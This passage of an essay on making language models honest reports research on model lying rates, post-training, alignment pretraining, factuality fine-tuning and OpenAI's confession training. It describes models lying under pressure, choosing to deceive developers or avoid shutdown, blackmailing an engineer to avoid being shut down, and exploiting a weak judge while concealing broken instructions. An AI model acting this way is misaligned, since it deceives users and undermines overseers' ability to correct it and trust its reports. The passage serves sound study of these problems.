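
By this measure, xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 45 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent. Models also evaded the question, so none was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. The automatic scoring agreed with the researchers' own labels 86 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

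Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model without a consistent belief cannot be counted as lying, and smaller models more often lack one. Still, the result gives no sign that greater knowledge makes a model more honest. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to developers' design decisions and fine-tuning, not to abilities gained in pretraining.

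This weakens the case for the accuracy view, at least as a route to honesty. Adding true statements to the training text should improve what a model says when asked neutrally, but it gives the model no obvious reason to say the same thing when a client would prefer a different answer. The source view is more promising, since a model that imitated people who keep to the facts under pressure might do so itself. MASK hasn't tested this, because it compares models by the amount of computing power used, not by their training text.

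As with TruthfulQA, evasion could make a model trained on guarded testimony look more honest than it is. MASK counts only outright falsehoods as lies, so it would not catch an assistant that misled with a true answer, as the film producer did in *Bronston*. Ren and colleagues separately report the share of explicitly honest answers, which would help show whether a model was dodging questions.

### What survives post-training

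Post-training can undo a gain from pretraining or make it unnecessary. GPT-4 was less well calibrated on exam questions after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, than before. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training also makes models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often. These are the falsehoods that accountable text seemed most likely to reduce, so an assistant may gain less from such text than its base model does.

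Hedging is particularly likely to be lost when a model is trained into an assistant. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, base models used more doubtful than confident wording, while models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human preferences used more confident than doubtful wording. The researchers looked for the cause in an open reward model, a program that scores answers during this training. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident wording 0.82 and doubtful wording −1.86. The human judgements used to train it leaned the same way, but only slightly. An assistant trained against a score like this will tend to lose any hedges it picked up from filings and testimony, including those that scientists used for good reason.

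Other habits from pretraining do last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and papers, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well or badly. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option.

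| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option in the article scenarios 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. Adding the good examples late also worked. When they made up half of a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, the rate after post-training was 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they were present throughout. Wang and Levy also used a billion tokens when they trained models on company filings, so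 an experiment of that size may be large enough to affect an assistant.

After post-training, however, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI unexpectedly chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. A developer who relies on results from a base model may therefore misjudge even whether a source of text helps or harms. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, used no reinforcement learning, and tested choices between two written options rather than conduct.

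Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did include reinforcement learning in *Teaching Claude Why*, which studied older versions of the company's assistant, Claude. Their main test put a model in fictional situations where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained the model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

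Neither study measured calibration or whether models told the truth about the world. In Tice and colleagues' models, scores on two tests of factual knowledge stayed level or fell slightly after training on the good examples. The documents also had an advantage over testimony and filings because they described the character the model would later play. A model trained on annual reports would have to infer how a careful person reports earnings, then apply that to itself as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found that even a small mismatch matters, since Claude behaved worse in one of their scenarios when the AI in the story had another name.

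One of their datasets consists of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the model's own misconduct on the tests to about zero, although the model faced no dilemma in the training conversations. Text about human choices can therefore change how a model acts. But Claude wrote this advice and revised it to fit the constitution, so the dataset is very different from a collection of what people said under oath.

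The same paper gives a reason to doubt that records of good conduct are enough. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation similar to those in the test lowered misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Accountable text resembles the examples without reasoning, since a certified report gives the figures but not anyone's reasons for not falsifying them. Some court opinions and cross-examinations do discuss why a false statement was wrong, so they may teach a model more than thousands of accurate balance sheets would. This is a guess that extrapolates from one kind of behaviour to another, but it would be inexpensive to test.

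### Training the model directly

A developer who wants a more truthful assistant can also reward truthfulness directly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a model write several answers to each request, scored the claims in each answer, and trained the model to prefer the answers with better scores. One version of the score checked claims against Wikipedia. Another used only the model's own confidence in each claim. The rate of factual errors was 58 per cent lower in biographies and 40 per cent lower in answers to medical questions than with the standard chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. No experiment with accountable text has produced a gain of that kind. However, the version without Wikipedia would reward a misconception that the model repeats confidently.

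Quote-tuning comes closer to the idea behind accountable text. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues rewarded a model for reproducing passages word for word from a trusted part of its training text, which increased such quotation by up to 130 per cent. The developer chooses which sources to trust, so the model doesn't have to infer this from style, and readers can look up the quoted passages. A developer could use filings or judgments as the trusted text, but the model would earn the same reward for quoting a false statement accurately as for quoting a true one.

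Both methods reward good statements without necessarily teaching a model when to say nothing. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits doubt. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs 9 points and a right one earns 1. A model with confidence c then expects

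c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9

points from answering, which is positive only if c is above 0.9. This gives the model an incentive much like the one that accountable authors face. Pretraining on their writing only shows it what people wrote when they had that incentive.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that, like immunity for a witness, removes the penalty for admitting misconduct. After a version of GPT-5 had answered, the researchers asked it for a second output reporting whether the answer had followed its instructions and where it had cut corners. They rewarded this report only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer.

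In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 40 per cent of cases, for example, it would have concealed about one instance in nine. When the model was trained with a weak judge that it could fool, it learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the separate reward for its confessions.

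OpenAI calls this a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Confessions mostly failed when the model seemed not to detect its own mistake. The same limit applies to errors from pretraining. If every training document that reports a fraudulent company's revenue gives the false figure, the model can repeat it and honestly report that it followed its instructions, so the confession would not reveal the error.
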